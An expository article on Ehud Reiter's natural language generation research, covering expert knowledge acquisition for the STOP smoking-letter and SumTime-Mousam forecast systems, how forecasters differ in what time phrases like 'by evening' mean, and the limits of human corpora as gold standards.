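# Ehud Reiter on acquiring knowledge for text generation and on how people differ in what words mean

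## What does a text generator need to know, and why was that knowledge hard to get from experts?

Ehud Reiter is a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who studies natural language generation (NLG), the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that write in human languages. He wrote a textbook on NLG with Robert Dale in 2000. According to the university, his work with Somayajulu Sripada on turning data into text led to the company Data2Text in 2009.

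The NLG programs Reiter was building around 2000 started from non-text data, such as a table of predicted wind speeds or the answers to a questionnaire. To write anything useful from such data, a program needs facts about the subject and the readers, and rules for putting those facts into words. Obtaining these facts and rules is called knowledge acquisition. In *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) looked back on two systems and reported that every acquisition technique they had tried had serious problems.

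NLG systems often work in three stages. Document planning decides what the text will contain and how to arrange it, microplanning decides how to express that content, and surface realisation turns the result into grammatical sentences. Suppose the data for a weather forecast show the wind changing direction at 1500 hours. Document planning decides whether to mention the change, microplanning picks a phrase for the time, perhaps "by mid afternoon", and surface realisation fits that phrase into a sentence that follows the grammar of forecasts. Somebody has to supply the rule for choosing the phrase, and also a rule for 1800, which could be "early evening" or "late afternoon".

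Such rules are domain communication knowledge, one of three kinds of knowledge that Reiter and colleagues distinguish, following the linguists Kittredge, Korelsky and Rambow. Domain knowledge concerns the subject itself, such as what smoking does to the lungs. Communication knowledge concerns language in general, such as English grammar. Domain communication knowledge concerns how people in a particular field convey information, including the usual layout of a document, its specialised vocabulary and what a writer may leave out. It plays a part in all language technology, including speech recognition, but may matter especially in text generation. Once developers have acquired a grammar, many programs can use it, and any medical expert system needs medical facts. But knowing the right tone for a letter to a smoker helps little in writing a weather forecast, so developers have to collect domain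 communication knowledge afresh for each application.

### Two programs and their experts

STOP was a program that wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking. Each smoker filled in a four-page tick-box questionnaire about habits, health, worries and earlier attempts to quit, and the program wrote a short letter based on the answers. It had to decide which topics to raise with each smoker and whether to sound encouraging or alarming. Its experts were three doctors, a nurse and a health psychologist, all unpaid. The doctors and the nurse knew how to talk to smokers, and the psychologist knew how to write general health leaflets, but none of them had ever written a personalised letter of this sort. Reiter, Robertson and Osman (2000) explained in *Knowledge Acquisition for Natural Language Generation* that nobody writes such letters by hand because it costs too much.

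SumTime-Mousam wrote marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs from numerical weather predictions. For 12 June 2002, the predicted wind was from the west-southwest at 0600, the southwest at 1800 and the south-southwest at midnight, with speeds varying between 7 and 10 knots. The program wrote "WSW 8-13 gradually backing SW by early evening and SSW by midnight", where "backing" means turning anticlockwise. It reported the changes in direction and left out the small changes in speed. A meteorological company used these texts as drafts for its forecasters to edit. Unlike the health professionals, the meteorologists who advised the project had experience writing the kind of text the program was to produce.

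One source of knowledge for SumTime-Mousam was a corpus, a collection of texts that forecasters had written in their normal work, but it had its own problems. For the other techniques, the developers asked experts how to write, recorded them writing, and had them correct the program's output.

### Asking experts how they write

At the start of the weather project, one of the meteorologists handed over a spreadsheet showing how he thought parts of a forecast should be produced. It included a rule for when a change in wind speed was worth reporting. If the final speed was 15 knots or less, the change had to be at least 10 knots. Between 15 and 40 knots, a change of 5 was enough, and above 40 it had to be at least 10 again. So a rise of 7 knots would be reported if the wind went from 18 to 25 knots, but not if it went from 5 to 12 or from 36 to 43.

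The thresholds make sense for someone unloading a supply boat at a rig. Light winds hardly affect the work, and nobody attempts it in very heavy winds, so moderate changes matter mainly in between. Sripada and Reiter built the first version of SumTime-Mousam largely on this logic and then compared it with forecasts that people had written. The comparison supported adjusting the threshold to the reader's purposes, but gave less support to using the size of a change to decide whether to mention it. A model that fits straight lines to the data and looks for changes of slope matched the forecasts better. If a wind climbs steadily from 16 to 31 knots, a size rule that measures from the last reported value would report three changes, while a single straight line covers the whole climb.

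When the developers put this to the meteorologist, he agreed that the slope-based model was probably better. He had chosen absolute sizes partly because they were easy to understand for someone who was neither a programmer nor a data analysis specialist. Psychologists have long known that experts find it hard to introspect on what they do, but part of the difficulty here was expressing a skill as an algorithm, which takes a different skill from forecasting. The meteorologist's agreement also helps because matching human forecasts is good evidence for a model only where those forecasts are good.

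Reiter and colleagues still recommend starting with direct questioning. The spreadsheet let them easily build a program that produced vaguely plausible text, and a doctor's flowchart, despite its weaknesses, served the same purpose in the smoking project. The experts could then react to a working prototype. The researchers think direct questioning might be enough in a field with a solid theory, where an expert can name the theory to follow.

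### Recording experts as they write

In a think-aloud session, an expert performs the task while explaining their reasoning into a recorder. Most of STOP's rules for content and phrasing came from 30 such sessions, in which the health professionals wrote letters for 24 real questionnaires. Six of the questionnaires were each given to two experts.

One doctor, writing to a man who had once given up smoking for at least a week, remarked that people who have tried once or twice are more likely to succeed later. He told the man this in the letter and added that most people who finally stop have failed once or twice before. From this the developers drafted two rules for letters to smokers who had tried before. One was to say that success is now more likely, and the other was to say that failed attempts are normal. After further sessions they settled on a more detailed rule. If a letter had a section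 on building confidence, that section would mention earlier attempts. It would give the length of an attempt that had lasted more than a week. For a shorter attempt, it would say how recent the attempt was, provided it fell within the past six months. In the finished letter, the doctor's warm paragraph was reduced to one line noting that the reader had stopped before for more than a month.

The same doctor also inferred from the man's address that he probably lived several floors up, was getting breathless on the stairs, and might end up unable to leave home. Reiter and colleagues judged that this reasoning required too much general knowledge of the world to put into their program.

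To check the rules, the team showed letters to smokers. People generally liked the section that listed their own reasons for and against smoking. But some wanted medical detail, which no expert had put in a letter, and some thought a more brutal tone would work better on them than the encouraging one the experts had used. The experts had also disagreed about sentence length, so the team had one expert revise a letter to be as easy to read as possible and another revise it to be friendlier. Of 20 smokers, 8 preferred the easy version, 9 preferred the friendly one and 3 saw no difference. A rule that picks one style for everybody would disappoint many readers, and 24 questionnaires are too few to show which smokers prefer which style.

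The most consequential mistake concerned practical advice on how to stop smoking. Some experts gave this advice to smokers who had no present intention of quitting, and others did not. The developers left it out for these smokers because, under a psychological theory called Stages of Change, it is inappropriate for them. Comments from smokers later suggested that this was wrong, so the mistake seems to have come from the theory used to settle the experts' disagreement.

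An individual expert's writing could also change over time. In February 1999 the team asked one doctor to write again for two smokers whose questionnaires he had first seen in November 1997. The new letters had much the same core content but expressed it differently. In 1997 he had told one smoker that nicotine patches double the chances of success for people who smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day. In 1999 he first used the smoker's answers to explain why withdrawal symptoms were likely, and then suggested patches. Five of seven smokers preferred the later letter, one preferred the earlier, and one thought them similar. This is weak evidence of improvement, since six people choosing at random would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. But the doctor's writing clearly did change, which weakens the case for resolving disagreements between experts by relying on just one of them.

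Reiter and colleagues had considered that remedy but doubted it, partly because different experts were good at different things. They also tried group discussions, which worked passably with two people and less well with more.

### Showing experts the program's drafts

In expert revision, the program writes a text first and the expert then says what to change. An early STOP letter told readers that there were lots of good reasons for stopping. An expert pointed out that the smoker had ticked the reasons listed and that the wording should make this clear, so the sentence became "It is encouraging that you have many good reasons for stopping". In the weather project, revision sessions changed how the program described days when little happened. The forecasters' routine editing of drafts provided more corrections of this kind.

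Experts disagreed less when revising than when writing, an advantage the developers had not planned. Reiter and colleagues suspect this was because the experts commented mainly on points they felt sure of. Smokers were less useful as revisers. They knew little about the project and tended to tell stories from their own lives. The most forthcoming were also well educated, which made it risky to generalise from them.

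Having experts revise generated letters rarely changes the program's design. An expert reading a finished letter notices a clumsy phrase or a missing sentence, but he can't see the scheme that sorted smokers into types and gave each type its own outline, so he has no reason to question it. One of STOP's experts said afterwards that he might have proposed larger changes if someone had explained the program's reasoning to him. Reiter and colleagues compare revision to local optimisation, a search that improves a solution in small steps and can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a quite different solution would be better.

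Reiter and his colleagues did not check the knowledge they got from revision as they had checked the rest, because they at first saw revision as a check in itself. They concluded that every technique had major problems, but for revision that conclusion therefore rests on their judgement about the limits of revision, not on errors found by a separate test.

### What the clinical trial tested

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of STOP with 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen. After six months, the researchers asked the smokers whether they had stopped, and tested saliva from those who said they had and agreed to give a sample.

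| Group | Smokers | Confirmed as having stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored STOP letter | 857 | 30 (3.5%) |
| Untailored letter | 846 | 37 (4.4%) |
| No stop-smoking letter | 850 | 22 (2.6%) |

The tailored letters did no better than the untailored one. Reiter, Robertson and Osman plainly reported this as a negative result in *Lessons from a failure* (2003), and noted that AI papers rarely report such results.

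Reiter, Robertson and colleagues (2001), in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, explain that the untailored letter was essentially STOP's output for a blank questionnaire, with some tidying by hand. Both letters thus contained advice and wording from the same experts. The trial therefore compared the rules for adapting a letter to its reader with the program's defaults, and the adaptation brought no visible gain. This result gives no reason to think that the experts' general advice was bad. If anything, the untailored letter seems to have helped a little, though after adjustment for differences between the groups its advantage over no letter fell just short of statistical significance (P=0.07).

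The trial also doesn't show which rule failed, but the decision about Stages of Change is a strong candidate. Because of it, only about a third of the tailored letters contained practical advice on stopping, while the untailored letter included it.

The same paper offers other explanations, which remain open. What a doctor's letter says may matter much less than receiving one. Useful tailoring may require far more information than a multiple-choice questionnaire collects. Or the letters may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, but too few people for the study to detect. This last explanation is plausible because the counts in the table are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 2.7 percentage points for tailoring to an advantage of 1.0 (a 95% interval, not adjusted for the larger share of heavy smokers in the tailored group), and a gain of one point would be medically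 worthwhile if tailoring were inexpensive. Lennox and colleagues did find that heavy smokers who had not quit were more likely to have moved closer to trying if they had received a tailored letter than if they had received none, but they thought this finding needed confirmation.

There is some later evidence that tailoring can work. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice*, the plan for a later trial of tailored stop-smoking advice, cites a Cochrane review of 25 trials in which smokers who received tailored materials were 1.31 times as likely to stop. The benefit was clearest when tailored materials were compared with no materials, which is the easier test. On balance, it looks as if the particular tailoring rules used in the earlier trial failed, but that trial could not show why.

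### Why the errors kept coming

Reiter and colleagues attribute the flaws to four features of the writing tasks. The tasks are complex, because people and language vary so much that a program needs rules for many special cases. They are often novel, so there are no true experts to consult or existing texts to study, because nobody does them by hand. They are also poorly understood, so developers have no good theory to fill the gaps between the cases they have seen. Finally, they have many acceptable solutions, so two competent writers with the same data will produce different texts, whereas two competent doctors should give the same patient the same diagnosis.

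The lack of theory may do more damage than it first appears. Colleagues had urged the STOP team to use argumentation theory, which concerns how to change people's beliefs, but most of the smokers STOP hoped to help already wanted to quit and needed encouragement to act. Stages of Change was the closest fit the team could find, and using it probably led to their worst mistake.

Two projects are too few to show how much each feature contributes. They suggest that novelty does not fully explain the problems, because SumTime-Mousam's early rules were flawed even though its developers could learn from experienced forecasters. Reiter and colleagues also believe that these problems are more severe in NLG than in other kinds of AI, but they offer no comparison to test this.

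They advise developers to mix techniques according to the stage of the work, using direct questions for a first prototype, think-aloud sessions and corpus analysis to fill it out, and revision to polish it. They also say developers should test knowledge with a different technique from the one that produced it, by checking what experts say against a corpus and asking experts to review what corpus analysis finds. Checking with a second expert or a held-back portion of the corpus is not enough, because either may share the faults of the original source. Another meteorologist, for example, might well have approved the meteorologist's spreadsheet. This advice was harder to follow for STOP, which had no corpus. Reiter and colleagues concluded that the expert sessions in that project had worked best as a source of hypotheses, which they should then have tested with statistics about smokers and small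 experiments.

No one has shown that a team following this advice ends up with a better program. In 2000 Reiter, Robertson and Osman said that a proper test would need two teams to build the same system, one with structured acquisition techniques and one without, and probably several repetitions to even out differences in skill and luck. They did not have the resources for this. Instead they asked five smoking-cessation counsellors to compare letters from an early prototype with letters from the trial version. Three thought the later letters were more likely to work, and two saw no difference. We can't tell from this how much of the improvement came from the experts' knowledge and how much from other development work. The case for the four causes and for the advice therefore rests on two projects by one research group, whose members both built the systems and judged what had gone wrong with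 them.

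## Do people mean the same thing by the same words?

A program that writes "by evening" for a change at 1800 relies on its readers to understand the phrase the same way. Researchers call choosing words for a given piece of information lexical choice. Programs usually do this with rules for when a word applies, which assume that the word has a definite meaning for the reader. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, argued that this assumption is often wrong. They held that people roughly agree on what a word means but may disagree about exactly which objects or events it covers. For example, two English speakers can both know what an evening is and still disagree about whether it includes six o'clock.

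Others had noticed this before. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg wrote in 1978 that one person may count ragtime as jazz but not blues, while another does the opposite, because they have heard different examples. Rohit Parikh showed people squares from a standard colour chart and asked whether each was red or blue. Their answers differed, even when he let them say that a description was partly true. The psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues studied how people name real objects, such as a pump-top dispenser of hand lotion, which people might call a "bottle" or a "container". The 76 native English speakers all agreed on a name for only 2 of the 60 objects.

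Parikh's experiment is closer to Reiter and Sripada's claim, because two people who classify the same square as different colours disagree about where the words apply. A difference in naming need not be a difference in meaning, since someone who calls the dispenser a container might also accept "bottle".

### Inferring the hour from the weather data

The marine forecasters rarely wrote clock times, and Reiter and Sripada knew of no standard list of time phrases that the forecasters followed. To find out what hour a forecaster meant, the researchers used a parallel text-data corpus, in which each text is stored with the data its author was describing. *Exploiting a parallel TEXT-DATA corpus*, by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, describes 1,119 forecasts for offshore oil fields, 1,045 of them with the matching wind predictions. (The 2002 paper counts 1,099 forecasts.) Five forecasters, known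 as F1 to F5, wrote them for real clients. The collection ends on 10 May 2002 because the company then installed SumTime-Mousam, whose drafts might have influenced what people wrote.

One of F3's forecasts, for 4 October 2000, began "WSW 20-24 backing SSW 10-14 by midday" and continued "then veering SW 24-28 by evening". The numbers are speeds in knots, and "veering" means turning clockwise. From 0900 onwards, the predictions in front of F3 were:

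| Hour | Wind direction | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0900 | SW | 14 |
| 1200 | SSW | 12 |
| 1500 | SSW | 18 |
| 1800 | SSW | 22 |
| 2100 | SSW | 24 |
| 0000 | SW | 26 |

To interpret "by midday", we look for the first entry with a south-southwesterly wind of 10 to 14 knots, which is the one for 1200. For "by evening", we look for a southwesterly wind of 24 to 28 knots. At 1800 the wind is still too light and from the wrong direction. By 2100 it is strong enough, but it doesn't turn southwesterly until 0000, so "by evening" seems to mean midnight in this forecast.

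The researchers first did this for the whole corpus in 2002 and then improved the procedure. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases* (2003), Reiter and Sripada used a program to split the wind statements into 8,198 phrases, each describing one state of the wind. They kept 3,654 that contained a time phrase, had a known author and matching data, and did not include a qualifier such as "mainly" or describe the wind as variable. They then looked for data entries with a speed inside the stated range and a direction within 12 degrees of the stated one.

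Of the phrases, 343 matched no entry and 1,434 matched exactly one. The other 1,877 matched several, usually because the wind was changing slowly. For these, the researchers chose the entry whose speed was closest to the middle of the stated range. This settled 1,105 phrases, and they dropped the other 772. In total, they aligned (matched) 2,539 phrases with an hour. They checked the procedure on phrases whose meaning they considered clear, such as "by 0600", "by midday" and "by midnight", and it gave the expected hour 86% of the time.

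The results for "by evening" were:

| Hour | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 13 | 77 |
| 2100 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 40 |
| 0000 | 2 | 9 | 80 | 5 | 14 | 110 |
| Other hours | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 22 | 91 | 34 | 42 | 236 |

(The published total for F1 is 37, but the individual counts and the overall total both require 47.)

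F1 and F4 mostly used the phrase for 1800, while F3 mostly used it for midnight. The forecasters agreed more on "by midday". They used it 239 times, 191 of them for 1200, and 1200 was the most common hour for each of the four forecasters who used it more than once.

Errors in the alignment are unlikely to explain this contrast, because they would have to move F3's evenings six hours later than F4's while leaving both forecasters' middays in the same place. F3's usage is also consistent, since their most common phrase for 1800 was "by late afternoon", and evening has to come after that.

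F5 used "by evening" almost equally for all three hours, so it is harder to argue that F5 had a private but definite meaning for the phrase. Sripada and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have been inconsistent partly because they wrote many forecasts a day under time pressure. The table therefore seems to show both stable differences between people and inconsistency in one person's usage. Both confuse readers equally, but only the stable differences support the claim that individuals attach different meanings to a phrase.

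The counts in the 2002 paper are smaller and somewhat different, because the earlier procedure aligned only 1,382 phrases and had an error rate of 22%. It found 149 uses of "by evening". F5 most often meant 2100 in the 2002 data (6 of 14 uses) and midnight in the 2003 data (14 of 42), but we can't conclude much about F5 from either figure. The main contrast became sharper with better measurement. The share of F3's uses that meant midnight rose from 57% to 88%, while F1 and F4 still mostly meant 1800. If alignment errors had caused the contrast, we would expect it to have shrunk.

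### Other words, and the objection about specialised language

The forecasters also differed in which words they used. Only one wrote "freshening" for a moderate increase in wind. When the wind dropped, they could choose between near-synonyms such as "easing" and "decreasing". Reiter and Sripada used a machine-learning program to look for rules behind the choice. F1 and F2 never used "decreasing" in the examples studied. F3's choice depended on the size and duration of the change in wind speed, and F4's on the size of the change or the date of the forecast. F5's choice depended only on the date, which suggests that this forecaster's habits had changed over time. The rules were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common verb, so they explained only part of the choice.

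Reiter (2018) recalls that one forecaster used "easing" only for low wind speeds and another only for high ones, so these two disagreed about when the word applies. Most of the variation in verb choice could still be personal taste, with the forecasters agreeing on what both verbs mean.

The group found something similar when it asked two experts to describe 38 short stretches of sensor readings from gas turbines. The experts never wrote exactly the same description. Both described six of the signals as oscillations, but one also used the word for two more. Reiter and Sripada suggest that the experts agreed when a signal looked much like a sine wave, the textbook oscillation, and could disagree when it did not. This fits the idea that people share a central example of a category but disagree about its boundaries. This is weak evidence, though, because an expert who didn't write "oscillation"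 might still have accepted the word if asked.

Some colleagues pointed out that weather forecasting has an established language of its own, with words that may work like technical terms, and wondered what would happen elsewhere. So the researchers gave a questionnaire to 21 postgraduates and academic staff at Aberdeen. It described several people and asked which of them "knows Java", a programming language. Everybody said no to someone who had merely heard of Java, and yes to someone who could write complex programs with an occasional look at the documentation. They split over the cases in between:

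| What the person can do | "Yes" answers out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Make very simple changes to an existing program | 3 |
| Build a very simple program with a special tool, but not write loops | 5 |
| Write programs with loops and libraries, but only within one class (a basic unit of Java code) | 13 |

Respondents could also tick "unsure", so the remaining answers were not all "no". Still, the survey recorded directly whether people thought a phrase applied, which the forecast corpus could not do. Respondents agreed on the extreme cases but not on those in between, even though they had similar backgrounds and might have been expected to agree more than the general public. The survey answers the objection insofar as it shows that such disagreement is not peculiar to forecasting. It can't show how common the disagreement is, because the researchers chose a phrase with an obviously fuzzy boundary.

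### From what writers did to what readers understand

The forecast corpus records how writers used phrases but not how anyone on an oil rig understood them, and people may well understand phrases more flexibly than they use them. Reiter has since reported that the project also held discussions with readers, and that some people took "by evening" to mean 1800, others 2100 and others midnight. He gives no counts, so this is weaker evidence than the corpus, but it bears more directly on the risk of misunderstanding. *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a 2020 post that Reiter wrote for Arria, a company that sells NLG software, explains why the group worried. If a forecast predicts heavy winds "by evening", meaning 1800, but the crew think it means midnight, they might plan to unload a supply boat at 2100.

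Studies of other phrases have found gaps between what writers mean and what readers understand. Reiter's post cites the psychologist Dianne Berry's work on medicine leaflets. EU guidance defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, but many of the people Berry studied took the word to mean about 50%. Gigerenzer (2005) reports that people in several European cities most often took a 30% chance of rain tomorrow to mean, incorrectly, that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought, also incorrectly, that it would rain over 30% of the area.

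The word "by" can also be ambiguous when it sets a deadline. "Midday" is a single point, so "by midday" leaves little room for doubt, but "evening" lasts several hours, and "by evening" could mean by its start or by its end. F1 and F3 might therefore agree about when evening falls and disagree only about which of these "by evening" means. Reiter and Sripada found the greatest variation in phrases that name a period without "early", "mid" or "late", as this explanation would predict. Three forecasters who wrote "evening" without "by" also differed in their typical hour, which counts against the explanation, but they used the phrase too rarely for this to be conclusive. Whichever word causes the disagreement, a crew planning its night's work is left unsure what time the forecast means.

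A forecaster may also have meant something other than what the data showed. Forecasters adjusted the computer's predictions using satellite images and their own experience, and sometimes reported changes in speed and direction as simultaneous when they were not. Some made mistakes. The researchers think this is why 343 phrases matched no entry, and it could also have caused some wrong matches. But if F3 had habitually expected the weather to change later than the computer predicted, we would see the same delay in "by midday", whereas 71 of F3's 85 uses of that phrase matched 1200. The data came at three-hour intervals, so the method couldn't detect finer differences, but it could easily detect the six-hour gap between 1800 and midnight.

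The five forecasters might have used words differently because their circumstances differed, rather than because they understood the words differently. In *Language Grounding and Context*, Reiter (2018) stresses how much words depend on context. For example, 30°C is hot in Antarctica but not in the Sahara. The forecasters, however, were writing for the same kind of reader, mostly about the same oil fields, from the same kind of data. The time of sunset did vary, and a minority of the people the group consulted thought that the meaning of "by evening" depended on it. Reiter and Sripada looked for seasonal changes in the forecasters' usage and found none. This is fairly informative, because the fields lie east of Shetland, where sunset shifts by more than six hours between midwinter and midsummer.

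Later research also found that "evening" is loose, though it mostly compared countries. Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, describes a study by Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez of when people in 53 countries posted greetings such as "good evening" on Twitter. The times varied with language and culture, in line with known differences in, for example, when people sleep. Shwartz also asked online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when each part of the day starts and ends. The average answers from each country were fairly similar for morning and noon, and less so for afternoon and evening. Some of the difference came from the languages themselves, since Portuguese uses "noite" for both evening and night.

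Differences between national averages don't show whether colleagues in one office differ. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, by Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), comes closer to answering that question. They asked people for comparisons, such as whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a dolphin, and the answers best fitted a model in which different people have different concepts of a penguin. This supports the general claim with a quite different method, but none of these studies repeated the analysis of time phrases with another group of forecasters.

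Psychologists have found that people in conversation adapt to each other's usage, an effect called alignment. Roy and Reiter (2005), in *Connecting Language to the World*, suggest that computer systems might adapt to the people they talk to in the same way. But writers and readers of documents often don't have the conversations in which they would discover that they mean different things by the same words. A forecaster, for example, writes for rig staff who may never talk to him and who also receive forecasts from four of his colleagues.

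### Choosing words for readers who differ

Parikh had proposed choosing words by their expected usefulness. If a reader has a probability *p* of understanding a word correctly, its value is *p* times the benefit of being understood, minus (1 − *p*) times the harm of being misunderstood. A program could calculate this for each candidate word and pick the highest. Reiter and Sripada found the idea interesting in theory but impractical for the systems they knew. It might just be possible to estimate *p*, for instance by asking readers, but the harm depends on what the reader will do with the text. Misreading "by evening" does no harm on a night when no one is working on deck, but might do a great deal when a supply boat is due. To calculate the harm, a program would need a detailed model of its users' work, and the experts advising the researchers said that such a model was probably impossible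 to build.

They suggested simpler policies instead. When each person will read only one text, a program should use words that all its readers are likely to understand in the same way. One of the experts on the smoking letters had given much the same advice. In weather forecasts, "by midnight" is therefore better than "by evening". Dictionaries offer limited help in finding such words. For example, they don't define "oscillation" precisely enough to settle whether the disputed turbine signals count as oscillations. Reiter later advised giving readers a questionnaire about specific words, since developers' intuitions only show how they themselves understand those words.

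Another precaution is redundancy, which means giving more information than a reader would need if everyone understood words alike. Suppose a program has to distinguish a red book with 100 pages from a blue one with 1,000. An algorithm that Dale and Reiter published in 1995 would produce "the red book", because the colour is enough to tell them apart. But Parikh's experiment suggests that some people might not agree about which book is red. "The thin red book" gives them a second clue. It takes slightly longer to read, and it helps only if people are less likely to disagree about the second clue than the first, as is the case here because one book has ten times as many pages as the other.

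Regular readers could instead learn how a program uses its words. The program could then use a richer vocabulary and write shorter texts, perhaps with some redundancy at first, but only if it never used "by evening" to mean 1800 one day and midnight the next. A program can be consistent in this way much more easily than five busy people can. In *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) describe how they built this consistency into SumTime-Mousam, whose wording they then tested on forecast users.

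The program's own phrases were a compromise. According to Sripada and colleagues, it wrote "by early evening" for 1800, "by evening" for 2100 and "by midnight" for 0000. "By evening" was the forecasters' most common phrase for 2100, but only 40 of its 236 uses in the corpus meant 2100. Someone used to the human forecasts would more often have expected midnight or 1800. The program therefore relied on readers to learn a new convention for this phrase, although a reader who assumed 1800 or midnight would be wrong by three hours instead of six.

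## Should human-written texts be the standard that a generator copies?

SumTime-Mousam wrote "by evening" for 2100, although the forecasters had mostly used the phrase for other hours. Its developers evidently decided that it should sometimes depart from the texts they had studied. Many developers instead treat human-written texts as a gold standard, training a program to reproduce them or scoring it by how closely its output matches them. Reiter and Sripada questioned this practice in *Should Corpora Texts Be Gold Standards for NLG?* (2002). Reiter and Belz summed up the objection in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), writing that corpus texts are often not good enough to serve as references.

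In 2003, Reiter and colleagues set out a detailed case against treating human-written texts as the standard. One problem is that writers differ from each other, which can make a corpus inconsistent even when each writer is consistent. The other is that writers sometimes make choices that suit themselves better than their readers. Reiter and colleagues thought this second problem was perhaps more fundamental, because no way of analysing a corpus removes it.

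### Consistent writers, inconsistent corpus

One of the first things the developers tried to learn from the forecasts was how to write wind speeds. They looked for the most common way of writing each number, and got "5" for five knots but "06" for six. The counts were:

| Forecaster | "5" | "05" | "6" | "06" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 7 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| F3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 364 |
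| F4 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 154 |
| F5 | 122 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Not known | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 133 | 49 | 135 | 531 |

F3 and F4 always wrote the leading zero, as in "08", while F1, F2 and F5 never did. A program that followed the totals would mix the two styles in one forecast, which none of the five forecasters did.

The totals come out this way because the forecasters also differed in which numbers they wrote. F1 never gave a speed as low as 5 or 6 knots and wrote "10 or less" instead. F3 always gave figures but strongly preferred even ones, and so wrote 364 of the 531 examples of "06" but gave 5 only once. F5 often gave low speeds and had no preference for even numbers, and so wrote 122 of the 133 examples of "5". The program would therefore have copied F5's way of writing 5 and F3's way of writing 6.

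A stray zero does little harm, but the same method gave worse results for time phrases. Reiter and Sripada list the phrase that the five forecasters, taken together, used most often for each hour. It was "by evening" for both 1800 and 2100, and "later" for both midnight and 0600. ("Soon" was the most common phrase for both 0300 and 0900, which may be reasonable, since each could be three hours into a forecast period.) Only forecasters F1 and F2 favoured "later" for midnight. F4 most often wrote "by midnight", which is far more useful to a crew planning its work.

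Reiter and colleagues discuss several remedies. Developers could learn from a single author, but they would lose much of their data, and F5's changing choice of verbs suggests that even one person's habits aren't fixed. Learning one rule for all single-digit numbers would make the program consistent, but somebody has to notice that these numbers should be treated alike, and the writer who uses them most may still determine which form the program learns. In the table, forms with a zero outnumber forms without one by 580 to 268, and F3 alone wrote 365 of the 580.

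A learning program could also take the author's identity as an input alongside the weather data, and so learn each person's habits separately. This requires a corpus that records who wrote each text, but many popular corpora did not. Without that information, developers may not realise that the authors differ, or even know whether they were people. Reiter (2017), in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example*, warned that the widely used Weathergov corpus probably contains computer-generated texts, in which case a system trained on it mostly learns another program's rules.

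Reiter and colleagues think the best remedy is probably to find choices that each author makes consistently but that differ between authors, and to turn these into settings. SumTime-Mousam had such a setting for leading zeros. To find these choices, developers have to analyse writers individually, which most published corpus studies had not done. The approach works only where writers have fixed habits, and F5 had none for "by evening".

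### Choices that suit the writer

If a southerly wind rises steadily from 10 to 20 knots over a calendar day, a forecaster might write "S 8-12 rising to 18-22" and leave out "by midnight". The researchers counted such cases and found that forecasters most often gave no time phrase (33%), followed by "later" (14%). They therefore programmed SumTime-Mousam to leave the phrase out.

Experts who reviewed the program's drafts said this was wrong, because forecasts were more useful if readers did not have to remember when each forecast period ended. The program had accurately copied a poor habit from the forecasters.

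Reiter and colleagues did not know why the forecasters wrote this way, but after discussions with the forecast managers they suggested haste as one possible cause. Computers constantly update the numerical predictions, and customers want a forecast based on the latest ones, so a forecaster who waits for new data has less time to write. If the newer data help the customer more than the missing words hurt, the forecaster is right to leave the words out. But SumTime-Mousam would save practically no time by omitting two words, so doing so would only make its text worse.

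A larger corpus would not solve this problem. It would give a more precise estimate of how often hurried forecasters leave out the phrase, and a better learning program would imitate them more exactly. Forecasts held back for testing would contain the same shortcut, so they would not reveal the mistake. The texts record what the writers chose but not why, so developers can't tell from them which habits help the reader and which only help the writer. Reiter and colleagues suggest asking experts to explain their choices as they write, since the explanations can help developers tell these habits apart.

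Their example is weaker than their argument, however. If forecasters left out the time phrase in 33% of cases, they included one in 67%. Omission was the most common choice only because the forecasters who included a phrase used many different ones. If the researchers had first asked whether forecasters usually gave a time, and only then which phrase they used, they would have derived the rule the experts wanted from the corpus. So this mistake, like the one about leading zeros, came partly from how they framed the question. Their argument still holds for any shortcut that most writers take, because a program would copy it whichever way the question was framed.

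### How forecasters changed the program's drafts

The program's daily use offers a way to check the explanation about haste. The Aberdeen group compared 2,728 of its drafts from June to August 2003 with the versions that forecasters edited and sent to clients, about a million words in all. They split the drafts into 73,041 phrases, each describing the weather at one point in time. Forecasters left 60% of the phrases unchanged and altered 30%. The remaining 10% had no counterpart in the edited version, usually because the forecaster disagreed with the program about which weather changes to report.

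Within the altered phrases, the researchers counted 54,919 separate changes:

| Type of change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting words | 35,874 | 65% |
| Changing a wind speed, direction or similar value | 10,781 | 20% |
| Replacing other words | 8,264 | 15% |

Deletions made up 70% of the additions and deletions. Some followed from an earlier edit. For example, a forecaster who removed one phrase had to remove the "then" that began the next. But some forecasters deleted the closing "by midnight" that the program now included on the experts' advice.

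Haste doesn't easily explain these deletions, because cutting "by midnight" from a draft takes longer than leaving it in. The forecasters may have kept a habit from when they wrote everything themselves and leaving out such phrases saved time. They may also have thought the shorter text was better for readers. In one case, the program's draft started with a southwesterly wind of 20 to 25 knots, "backing SSW 28-33 by midday", and ended with the wind "gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight". The forecaster cut this to "SW 22-27 gradually increasing SSW 34-39". The researchers thought the forecaster might have wanted to stress that the wind would rise all day and seen everything else as a distraction. If so, some of the brevity in the original corpus may also have been meant to help readers, and the forecasters disagreed with the experts about what readers need.

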